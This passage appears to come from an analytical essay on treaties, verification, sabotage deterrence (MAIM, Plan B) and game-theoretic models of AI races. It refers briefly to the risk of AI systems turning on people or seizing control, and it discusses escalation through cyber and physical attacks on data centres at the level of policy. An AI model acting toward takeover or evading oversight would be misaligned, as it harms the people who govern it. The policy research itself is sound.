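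Under the plan, each country would build its data centres within the other's reach, American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that either side could destroy the other's if the deal failed. Davidson doubts that a government would destroy the other side's data centres when it would lose its own in return. He leans towards freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly, although software leaks more easily to secret projects. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the plan's own list of open problems, accepts that a version limiting computing power would be easier to enforce.

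### Why a developer might want one

A developer might prefer a ban to a race because the ban would stop its rivals too. Suppose a company values winning the race at 100, losing it at 20, a catastrophe at 0, and a ban that lets it keep its present business at 50. If it sees a 20 per cent chance that the race ends in catastrophe, it should prefer the ban unless it thinks its chance of winning, if catastrophe is avoided, is above 53 per cent. If it sees a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, that threshold rises to 79 per cent. At most one company can have odds that good, though several may think they do.

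An effective ban would also remove a common excuse for racing. Scher and colleagues cite Musk, who has indicated that he joined the race because superintelligence was coming with or without him.

The two proposals would suit different companies. Under Plan A, Meta or Alibaba could learn Anthropic's methods by reading them. MIRI's treaty is much harsher, but it would do more to protect the leader's position. Nobody could legally train a rival to the leader's best existing model, and the leader could keep selling it as far as the rules on use allowed, though open-weight models already in circulation would limit what it could charge.

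### Who keeps the lead

The United States and China would also have to agree on who ends up ahead. Friedman argues that Plan A attracts China by offering it American algorithms and time to catch up, and that Washington would find these concessions the hardest to accept. If the deal preserved the American lead instead, Beijing would see it as containment, and better inspections would not resolve either objection.

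By Davidson's figures, the American share of the world's AI computing power would fall under Plan A from 80 per cent before the deal to 35 per cent in 2040, while China's would rise from 8 to 20 per cent. America's tenfold advantage would shrink to less than twofold, and China would have the algorithms too. Davidson thinks China could well become dominant if the deal then broke down.

MIRI's proposed treaty might annoy both the American and Chinese governments. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks, since American companies could no longer extend it. But the strongest existing models would still be American, and Chinese companies could not legally train equally capable ones.

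Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the leading naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. It shows that countries ahead in an arms race sometimes accept limits below what they already have. It also shows that a country can stop accepting a fixed ranking. The treaty allowed Japan three tons of large warships for every five it allowed Britain and the United States each, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

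Fear of catastrophe can make a deal possible. Suppose the United States expects to end up with 80 per cent of the power AI brings if it races, while China, which rates the American lead less highly, expects 50 per cent, and that a deal carries Kokotajlo's 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Each side accepts the deal if its share under it, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, is greater than what it expects from racing.

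| Risk of catastrophe in a race | Smallest share the US accepts | Smallest share China accepts | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 47% | No |
| 50% | 47% | 29% | Yes |

In this example, a deal becomes possible once both governments estimate the risk from racing at more than about 35 per cent. Kokotajlo thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. In September, by contrast, Trump gave America's lead as his reason for refusing further cooperation.

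China may not be keen on a deal either. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, puts the American lead in models at perhaps eight months and points out that China leads in batteries, electricity and industrial robots. A confident China might see no need for such an intrusive agreement. Kokotajlo replied that whichever side is falling behind has more reason to want a deal, so if China caught up, the United States would become more interested. He is probably right, but a deal needs both countries to want it at the same time. Friedman adds that Chinese leaders could understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control.

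A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog suggested a more modest view of Plan A, in which the United States would give up part of its lead for several years of alignment research, expecting China to cheat a little and eventually leave the agreement. An American president might find that easier to defend than a permanent settlement, as long as the research was finished in time.

### Counting chips

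Arms control treaties usually limit things that inspectors can count, such as missiles. A model is a file that anyone can copy, so both proposals would have inspectors count chips instead. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that this can work because frontier training needs huge amounts of computing power, in large data centres that are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds that countries could verify many agreements without speculative technology, though some would need major investment.

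Even with good monitoring, governments might not know when to act. The critique of Plan A notes that radar can detect a missile launch, but nothing comparable shows that an AI is about to become dangerous. Leaders would have to rely on experts who often disagree. They might be certain that a rival had moved some chips but not know whether that justified destroying its data centres.

### Power in two capitals

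A ban strong enough to work could also be dangerous if the wrong people controlled it. Neither proposal creates a world government, but MIRI's treaty gives the main decisions to the United States and China, and other members can only recommend amendments. In Plan A, each country regulates its own companies, and the other countries can see what those companies are doing.

Plan A says little about how the two governments would settle disagreements. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the president and Xi Jinping "bargain and threaten" until they agree. The critique's objection is that countries sign agreements partly to avoid settling disputes by raw power. Kokotajlo replied that even this arrangement would be better than the present situation, and invited people to propose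 a better one.

MIRI's rule is clearer. If the two governments disagree, the limits stay as they are. Neither government can loosen the ban alone, but either can block the other from tightening it when algorithms improve. The head of the technical body can make urgent changes, but these lapse after 30 days unless both governments approve them.

The critique's other concern is surveillance, because Plan A would let governments read most of what people ask AIs at a time when businesses and politicians use AI for nearly everything. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander rejects the charge of a "global panopticon" because the chip rules are meant to let each country know where the other's chips are. But reading what passes through the chips is much more intrusive than knowing where they are. Kokotajlo says the plan would still work with far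 more private use than the scenario allows.

Supporters of both proposals answer that a race would concentrate power even more. Scher and colleagues think a race could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Plan A would spread frontier AI among more companies and countries. But a commenter on the critique points out that governments able to carry out the plan could also drop its privacy protections and keep the rest. Kokotajlo accepts that this could happen, but says the same is true of the other proposed plans.

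### Later cures

A strict ban could delay cures for much longer than a waiting period would. This objection is weaker against Plan A, which projects economic growth of about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33 and cures for many diseases before 2040. Kokotajlo thinks even AI frozen at today's level would, over 20 years, change the world as much as the internet did.

However, Plan A's promised benefits come largely from AIs as capable as the best human experts, which MIRI's treaty would stop companies from building. Scher and colleagues would allow exceptions for medical technology and self-driving cars, and people could keep using current models. Patients who need a discovery that those models can't make might wait decades. Scher and colleagues accept that delay because they think alignment may take that long.

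### What developers can do now

A developer can make a treaty easier to verify, even though it can't sign one. Kokotajlo wants companies to set up divisions that build monitoring devices, tools for auditing without exposing secrets, and kits that restrict existing chips to running models, not training them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes equipment that engineers could in principle build from off-the-shelf parts and add to existing hardware, without any confidential data leaving the site. A company could install a prototype in one of its data centres and invite outsiders to try to defeat it. This would probably carry less antitrust risk than agreeing with rivals on a pace of development.

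Companies could also tell governments where their data centres are and protect employees who report violations. Scher and colleagues ask everyone not to build secret data centres, because these would make a later agreement harder to reach.

Developers can support national laws before there is a treaty. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate first and then invite China to match it. He believes that slowing American progress would also slow Chinese progress, which largely depends on it. If so, a lone American pause might gain more than the six months that Scher and colleagues expect. One rule he suggests would require companies to use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20 per cent for research.

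A developer would risk very little by merely endorsing Plan A in public. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, Friedman reports 3 to 15 per cent, and Lawfare says Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate. At those odds, a company could endorse the plan and expect never to have to publish its research. Paying for monitoring equipment and letting inspectors test it would be better evidence that the company wanted the plan to succeed.

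## Prevention by threat of sabotage

MIRI's draft treaty keeps sabotage as a last resort. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They think the threat of sabotage could restrain even governments that never sign a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google. Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time and now leads AI at Meta.

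The argument starts with a government that thinks a rival is about to build superintelligence. The rival may gain weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence if it keeps control of the superintelligence, and everyone is in danger if it doesn't. Either way, the government has a reason to disrupt the project, and a promise of peaceful use won't reassure it. The rival has the same reason to disrupt the government's projects. If both sides understand this, neither should expect a bid for dominance to succeed, so neither makes one.

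Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* separates the prediction that the United States won't build superintelligence alone, because China will threaten or attack its projects, from the recommendation to help bring about a world in which both countries advance slowly under that threat. The prediction depends on a series of steps, the last of which is the United States backing down to avoid a world war. If there were three steps, each 70 per cent likely given the ones before, the prediction would have a 34 per cent chance of coming true. The recommendation could still be sound, since governments that are likely to try sabotage anyway have reason to make it less dangerous.

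### The ladder and the safeguards

The threats form an escalation ladder, from espionage to covert interference with training, then more open cyberattacks, and finally physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want measures to keep a limited attack from turning into a war.

| Measure | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Discuss red lines and the ladder in advance | Rivals know what will provoke an attack, and can recognise a limited one |
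| Build large data centres away from cities | An attack kills fewer people |
| Avoid drastic hardening of AI projects | Each side stays confident that it could stop the other |
| Let rivals verify what data centres are doing | Attackers can spare those that only serve customers |

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) name one main red line, an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research. A developer that kept people in charge of its research could keep training and selling new models, so MAIM would restrict it much less than MIRI's treaty would.

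The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), but under MAD a country that launches nuclear weapons can expect nuclear retaliation, whereas under MAIM a country attacks before its rival's project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran, unlike China and the United States, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### The leader as a target

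A developer can't lawfully sabotage a foreign competitor, so in this strategy it is mostly a potential target. A single-lab lead makes the leading developer more worth attacking, because a foreign government that disables it delays the country's progress only until the next domestic developer catches up. Disabling the leading American developer would delay the United States by about three weeks if the second were three weeks behind, but the delay could be six months if the second were six months behind. Close competition at home therefore gives the leader some protection.

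The leader may want to hide its progress. This would protect it if the secrecy were perfect, but a rival that detects partial secrecy will infer that there is something to hide. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, a foreign intelligence service would have had to guess whether the company was holding back anything stronger. Published test results and outside evaluators can reduce that uncertainty. But openness reassures a rival only if the truth is less alarming than what it feared. If a company proved it was six months from superintelligence, for example, it would make an attack more likely.

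Security measures can have a similar effect, because a company that protects its weights against foreign spies also makes it harder for them to learn that it is far from the red line. Strong weight security is part of the same proposal's non-proliferation strategy, so MAIM will depend more on official inspections as companies adopt it.

### Threats that rivals believe

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds that MAIM in its current form doesn't meet standard conditions for deterrence: a clearly communicated red line, a trigger for the response, and a credible commitment to impose a penalty.

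Eight days after the proposal appeared, the RAND Corporation published a critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Mazarr restates its main points in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He thinks the threat isn't credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A few dozen sites may be enough, since the largest data centres hold much of each country's computing power, but that still means dozens of attacks on a nuclear-armed country. China would have the harder task because it would have more targets to hit, further away, and its own AI companies use chips from some of the factories it would want to destroy.

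Hendrycks and Khoja reply that modern AI development is easy to disrupt. Security at most companies is lax, huge data centres are hard to put underground, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Intelligence agencies also need little excuse to spy on a rival or prepare a cyberattack. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by supporters of MAIM, calls for the United States to expand its cyberattack capabilities.

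Governments would probably carry out limited sabotage, but the most believable attacks are also the easiest to survive. A company can repair the damage from a cyberattack, fix the flaw that let the attackers in, and start training again. Only a much larger attack would stop a determined country, and a nuclear-armed government would hesitate to order one.

### Seeing the trigger

A government also has to know when to attack, and Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that it would. Spies can count chips and data centres, but they could miss a better algorithm, which may matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 took senior American officials by surprise in January 2025. Arnold writes that if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a superintelligence project and attack. It might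 also miss a new kind of model and not respond at all.

Better spying could create new problems. Agents who check how close a company is to superintelligence could also steal its methods for building it, and the company's government can't easily tell which they are doing. A country might also spread false information to make its progress look slower.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied to Arnold's objection five weeks later in the same magazine, which Hendrycks edits. They agree that poor visibility and sudden advances make conflict more likely, but think this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They add that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly where that line is.

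The comparison only partly supports their case. A country knows when its power grid has gone down, even if its red line was vague, but it may not know when a foreign laboratory has fully automated its research. AI takes over that work task by task, and the change is not visible in satellite images of the data centre.

David Abecassis, one of the researchers behind MIRI's treaty, also warns that an intelligence recursion might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years. They also suggest that better monitoring would let governments set earlier red lines. Earlier red lines would leave more time but also forbid more of what developers already do.

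### Strike or wait

As an example with invented figures, suppose a government thinks there is a probability *p* that a rival is close to dominance. If it waits and the rival is close, it loses 100 points. If it attacks, it loses 30 points to retaliation whether or not the rival was close, and the attack has a 60 per cent chance of stopping a real bid for dominance. Its expected loss is then 100*p* if it waits and 30 + 40*p* if it attacks.

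| Chance that the rival is close | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from attacking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 34 | Wait |
| 30% | 30 | 42 | Wait |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | Equal |
| 70% | 70 | 58 | Attack |
| 90% | 90 | 66 | Attack |

Attacking is better above 50 per cent. That threshold would fall to 30 per cent if attacks always worked, and attacking would never be worthwhile if they worked less than 30 per cent of the time.

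The quality of the government's intelligence also matters. Suppose a poor intelligence service raises the alarm in 80 per cent of cases where the rival is close and 20 per cent of cases where it isn't. For a good service, the figures are 95 and 5 per cent.

| Estimate before the alarm | Intelligence | Estimate after the alarm | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Poor | 31% | Wait |
| 10% | Good | 68% | Attack |
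| 30% | Poor | 63% | Attack |
| 30% | Good | 89% | Attack |

A government with poor intelligence ignores its own warnings when suspicion is low, so a rival can make a real bid without being stopped. When suspicion is high, the government attacks, and 37 per cent of its attacks hit a rival that wasn't close. Good intelligence cuts that share to 11 per cent.

A government could also wait for confirmation and attack only if the rival proved to be close. If the rival is 70 per cent likely to be close, waiting reduces the expected loss from 58, the figure for attacking at once, to 49. But if there is an even chance that confirmation would come too late, the expected loss from waiting is 59.5, slightly worse than attacking at once. Faster AI progress makes late confirmation more likely, which strengthens the case for attacking on incomplete evidence.

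Arnold describes a self-reinforcing fear in which each side expects to be attacked if it looks close, and so wants to attack first. If that fear adds 20 points to the loss from waiting, the threshold for attacking falls from 50 per cent to 17. An alarm from the poor service would then be enough to start an attack even when suspicion had been low. Rehman and his co-authors called this prospect a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

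### How much time an attack buys

Fast growth in the supply of AI chips limits the lasting damage from destroying a rival's stock. Suppose a country's stock is on course to triple in a year and an attack destroys 90 per cent of what it has now. If new chips keep arriving on schedule, the stock returns to its old size in seven months and reaches the level planned for the end of the year only about three months late. The research lost in the meantime adds to the delay.

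Destroying chip factories would delay a rival for longer, because there are few of them. This works best years before superintelligence, when the rival has yet to acquire most of the chips it will need, but at that stage there is little evidence to justify an attack. Destroying data centres and factories together would probably delay the rival by one to five years. In the last year before superintelligence, the delay might be at most three years.

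A government under attack could recover some of that time by giving its leading developer most of the country's surviving chips. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, might even leave the leading American developer with more computing power than it would otherwise have had. By then, the developer's managers would probably be working for the government.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect MAIM to last as long as MAD has. They hope it will hold for some years, until governments can move to a more stable arrangement with verification. A three-year delay could be enough. But governments that had just bombed each other's data centres would find it hard to cooperate on one, and safety researchers might spend those years in secret military projects.

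### Whether restraint pays

Even a believable threat fails if the threatened country gains nothing by giving in. Rehman and his co-authors point out that a country is about as badly off if it stops its AI programme as if the programme is sabotaged, since it loses the programme either way. It may as well continue and hope the attack fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja would aim the threat at the riskiest methods, so a country that gave them up could keep the rest of its programme. They also note that a country determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. This is a better answer than their appeal to norms, which they expect to shift towards accepting sabotage as self-defence. But it works only if the country making the threat doesn't sabotage one that has given up those methods.

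Suppose a country values winning the race at 100, continuing within the limits at 50 and losing its programme at 0. If sabotage would stop an attempt to win 60 per cent of the time, racing is worth 40, so the country should accept the limits. But if complying still carries a 30 per cent chance of losing its programme to a mistaken attack, accepting the limits is worth only 35, and the country should race. Mistaken attacks therefore weaken deterrence as well as causing direct damage.

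Some critics go further and argue that MAIM has no stable equilibrium. Neither side gains by attacking first under MAD, because the other could still destroy it. But sabotage under MAIM may fail or only cause a delay, and winning is worth so much that each side does better by racing. In the example, if winning is worth 200, racing is worth 80, which is much more than restraint is worth.

One version of the argument treats the prize as potentially infinite. That assumption is too strong, because it implies that MAD would fail too. Any chance of an infinite prize would be worth any risk, including nuclear war. With a prize of 200, restraint is still better if sabotage works more than 75 per cent of the time and mistaken attacks are rare. The critics are right that restraint gives a country no protection when neither side can see what the other is doing, because a restrained country is then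 as likely to be attacked as a racing one.

Hendrycks and Khoja object to judging MAIM by the standards of MAD, which has lasted even though its own assumptions have been strained. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney had doubted, among other things, that a victim could tell who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the victim doesn't need to know, because sabotage stops a project whoever is behind it. But they also want early, limited attacks to serve as warnings, and an attack is not much use as a warning if the company mistakes it for a cooling system failure.

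### Surviving an attack

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also watch the other closely, keep up in AI, and make its own industry and society harder to damage. He calls this "Resilient Equilibrium" and thinks it is closer to what kept the peace in the Cold War, when each side knew that the other could survive a first strike and retaliate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

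Mazarr would have developers disperse, conceal and defend their data centres, while Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a hidden, heavily protected race would cause panic. Protection also takes time to build, so a rival that expects to lose its ability to stop a project has a reason to attack before the protection is complete.

Mazarr's approach depends on superintelligence arriving in many small steps, and at different times in different fields, so that no government ever has to choose between attacking and submitting. He wrote before the acceleration that Amodei dates to the summer of 2026. That acceleration makes slow progress look less likely, though progress could still be uneven across fields.

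### Plan B

Threats of sabotage can also support an agreement. Under Plan A, each country builds data centres where the other could destroy them. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* calls this a version of MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to make such agreements easier to reach, because neither side would accept a halt that it couldn't enforce.

The AI Futures Project's Plan B uses sabotage without an agreement. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Marsh on the group's blog, describes an early version. The US government would build a lead of at least a year, coordinate with willing developers and sabotage the others, including Chinese projects. It would then use the lead for automated alignment research. By July 2026 the group was using "Plan B" for a more openly hostile plan, which SmarterX, an AI education company, describes as fighting China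 with a US-led coalition.

In the July scenario, the president declares that no rival may reach superintelligence first and merges the American AI companies into a single project under presidential control. Cyberattacks on Chinese data centres and chip factories escalate to physical strikes. By 2031 analysts still expect China to reach superintelligence before the end of the year. The president can either hand power to AIs that may not be trustworthy or go to war. The scenario's advice would be to reject both options and look for a better plan.

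MAIM and Plan B use the same weapons for different purposes. MAIM is supposed to stop either country from dominating, whereas in Plan B the United States sabotages China to become dominant first. By the logic of MAIM, China should respond to Plan B by attacking the American project.

The AI Futures Project ranks Plan B below an agreement partly because Plan B is hard to end. Marsh lists the ways it could end: the United States could impose its will on the world, hand control to AIs too early, provoke China into a war, or make a deal after all. A late deal would be harder to verify, because both countries would have spent years making chips in a hostile atmosphere. Marsh thinks the risk of a takeover by AIs or by a small group of people would be roughly half as high with an early deal. Under Plan B, leaders could restrict the best models to themselves and say that the contest with China required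 it.

Marsh does see one argument for preparing to sabotage, which is that China would have more reason to make a deal if it expected to do badly in a race. But he is wary because the same preparations would make racing more attractive to the United States and increase distrust on both sides. He would rather start with the chip tracking and monitoring equipment that an agreement would need.

An American developer might welcome Plan B at first, since it would get government money and chips while its Chinese competitors came under attack. But its data centres would become military targets, and even the leading company would lose its independence to the national project, including control over when to slow down.

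## When slowing down pays and when racing pays

How strong a threat, treaty or agreement has to be depends on whether developers are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Developers in a stag hunt will cooperate if they have good reason to trust each other, but in a prisoner's dilemma they need a law or a penalty to make them do so. Researchers have built formal models of AI races since at least 2013. They disagree about which game is more realistic, though much of the disagreement comes from assigning different values to the same few quantities.

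### Cutting safety to win

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

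A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If two teams know neither their own capability nor the other's, and both choose the same safety level *s*, each wins half the time. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

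- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the extra chance is worth *es*ε/μ.
- In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous by ε. That costs it ε/2.

A team gains by cutting safety as long as *es*/μ is greater than one half. The teams therefore settle at *s* = μ/(2*e*), or at complete safety if that exceeds 1. With μ = 1.5 and *e* = 1, they choose *s* = 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25 per cent. If enmity (*e*) falls to 0.5, they take no risks.

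With *n* teams, the gain from cutting safety stays the same, but the expected harm to each team falls to ε/*n*, because a team's own unsafe AI harms it only if it wins, which it expects to do one time in *n*. Five teams settle at *s* = 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

Knowing more about rivals can also raise the risk. Suppose both teams know that one of them is ahead by Δ. The team behind can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's. Its payoff would then be slightly less than *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win. Undercutting brings no gain if *es* is at most Δ, so the leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/*e* without being undercut. A leader that is well ahead can therefore be careful, but two bitter rivals that know they are exactly level take no precautions.

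The formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 1.5:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Once teams know their own capability, learning their rivals' can lower the risk slightly if enmity is low, as in the second row. More teams can also lower the risk when each knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams gamble then, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

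*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In this model too, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk. Mergers can therefore make the race safer in some circumstances, as can rules on resources. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them.

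In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once and never sees what the others chose. A team therefore can't slow down in response to a rival slowing down, or speed up in response to a rival cheating. An agreed slowdown depends on both kinds of response.

### A moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, written in September soon after Amodei's first pacing essay, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment and see each other do it.

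Each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). The safety threshold is the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and it would end both firms' profits for good. The hazard, or the rate at which disasters arrive, stays the same or rises as that firm gets further above the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove the danger until the threshold catches up, because the firm is still using the model it has already built.

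A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, and α is larger than β. The firm discounts future profit at rate *r*. Fudenberg and Koh define the effective hazard λ as the constant hazard that would give racing from the safety threshold the same value as it has under the actual hazard, which may rise.

If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β. Each unit of current profit is then worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) in total. If both pace, moving along the threshold at speed *g*, profits grow at only *g*(α − β) but there is no risk, so the total is 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)). Pacing together is worth more than racing together when

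λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth that the two firms give up by pacing. If the hazard is lower than that, lasting restraint is impossible, because joint racing is worth more than pacing and either firm can get at least the value of joint racing by choosing to race, whatever the other does.

A second cutoff applies to a firm whose rival always races. If the two are level, slowing down doesn't improve safety, because the rival's models are just as dangerous. But a firm slightly ahead can stay at the safety threshold until the rival catches up. Until then, it avoids the hazard λ but gives up (1 − *g*)α in growth. The rival's progress hurts it equally whether or not it slows down, so β doesn't affect the choice. When λ > (1 − *g*)α, the leader gains by slowing down, so a race in which everyone always goes at full speed is not stable.

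In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not lasting pacing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing by all |

In the example, the hazard is 0.9, and the leader is at the safety threshold with its rival slightly behind. Suppose the rival never slows down. If the leader slows to the pace of safety until the rival draws level and then races, it gets 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit. It gets 0.3448 if it races throughout, so it should not slow down for such a rival.

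If the rival also slows down once the two are level, the same slowdown is worth about 0.370. The leader would therefore gain by slowing if it saw even a 17 per cent chance that the rival would join in. The chance can be this low because the leader sees at once whether the rival has joined in, and if it hasn't, the leader has lost only a small head start.

The units in the example are arbitrary. If one unit of time is ten years, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 20 per cent a year, a rival's lowers it by 10 per cent, and the firm discounts the future at 30 per cent a year. Pacing then becomes possible when the risk of disaster reaches about 5 per cent a year, and racing breaks down at about 10 per cent. If all these rates were five times as high, the cutoffs would be a 22 per cent and a 39 per cent chance of disaster within a year, so a fast-growing industry that cared only about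 profit would accept a great deal of danger.

That result depends on the assumption that the firms would lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took into account the harm to everyone else.

Stronger rivalry has a mixed effect. A larger β lowers the first cutoff, because two racing firms gain little when each cancels most of the other's progress, but it doesn't change the second. The range in which both outcomes are stable is therefore (1 − *g*)β wide, so as competition increases, the outcome depends more on whether the firms trust each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, enmity only adds to the danger.

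Firms give up less by holding back when safety research is faster. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. At a constant hazard of 0.9, both outcomes were previously possible, but the permanent race no longer is. This effect is limited if the hazard grows in proportion to a firm's distance above the threshold. That distance then grows more slowly for racers as *g* rises, so the effective hazard also falls, and racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost at full speed.

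Firms also have to start pausing in time. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms in the example will pause together only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 units of time, or 15 months on the ten-year scale. If they are further above the threshold, they keep racing, because a longer pause would mean giving up too much growth while the danger continued. A company that believes it is far above the safe threshold may therefore have less reason to stop than one that has just crossed it.

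The example assumes that both firms have the same top speed, however capable their models are. Recursive self-improvement would break that assumption, since a firm that got ahead could then go faster. The example also assumes that safety advances at a fixed rate, however much the firms spend on it, and that both firms know where the threshold is. In practice, developers disagree about how dangerous their present models are, and Amodei expects better models to make alignment research more productive. If he is right, stopping too early might lower *g*.

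### Models that rivals haven't seen

Companies use their best models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by assuming that a new model stays hidden for a lag *L*, and earns profits and creates risk only once the firm deploys it. A firm that has promised to pace can then race in secret during the lag and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). Once the rival finds out, it races too, but it can't close the gap because both are now at top speed. A longer lag makes cheating more profitable.

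Below the first cutoff, pacing fails whatever the lag, and above the second it can survive any lag. Between them, it survives only if the lag is short enough. For the example's values and a constant hazard, their formula gives these limits:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing is stable | If one unit is ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 11 months |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 2 years |
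| 0.8 | 0.35 | 3½ years |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 6 years |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

If everything happened ten times as fast, the limits in the last column would be a tenth as long, so 11 months would become about one month. Anthropic kept its first Mythos-class models to itself for about two months. That would be harmless in a slow race but could be long enough to ruin an agreement in a fast one.

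Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous, but the two models deal with different kinds of knowledge. A leader who learns that a rival is close behind is tempted to cut safety, whereas firms that would quickly learn of a broken promise have reason to keep their own. An evaluator's report could easily reveal both a rival's progress and its violations, so its effect would depend on whether the firms had an agreement to protect.

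### Waiting for the other to stop

Faster news can also undermine an agreement. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) studies a harsher version of the problem, in which a firm that stops can never start again and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If each firm is sure that the other is rational, even fairly slow news is enough to prevent endless racing. In one example, racing forever can be sustained only if news of a stop takes more than 15 units of time on average to arrive.

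The difficulty comes when each firm thinks the other might be a type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh call this type "crazy", but a sane developer that thought the risk was near zero would behave the same way.

Two firms with this doubt can agree to stop on the same date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster news about whether the other firm has stopped helps the firm that goes first, because a rational rival will respond sooner. But it makes an agreed date harder to keep, because each firm is tempted to race past the date until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and when news travels fast it loses little by waiting.

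In the example, it can be enough for each firm to give the other only about an 8 per cent chance of being rational, because endless racing is so much worse than stopping together.

| Average delay before the news arrives | What rational firms can do |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 units | Stop together on an agreed date, though racing forever is also stable |
| Between 0.56 and 2.3 units | Only race |
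| Less than 0.56 units | Stop first and expect a rational rival to follow |

A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore destroy an agreement that a larger improvement would make possible again. This matters less for a slowdown than for a permanent halt, because a developer that can resume at any time risks less by slowing first, as the leader did in the September example.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game

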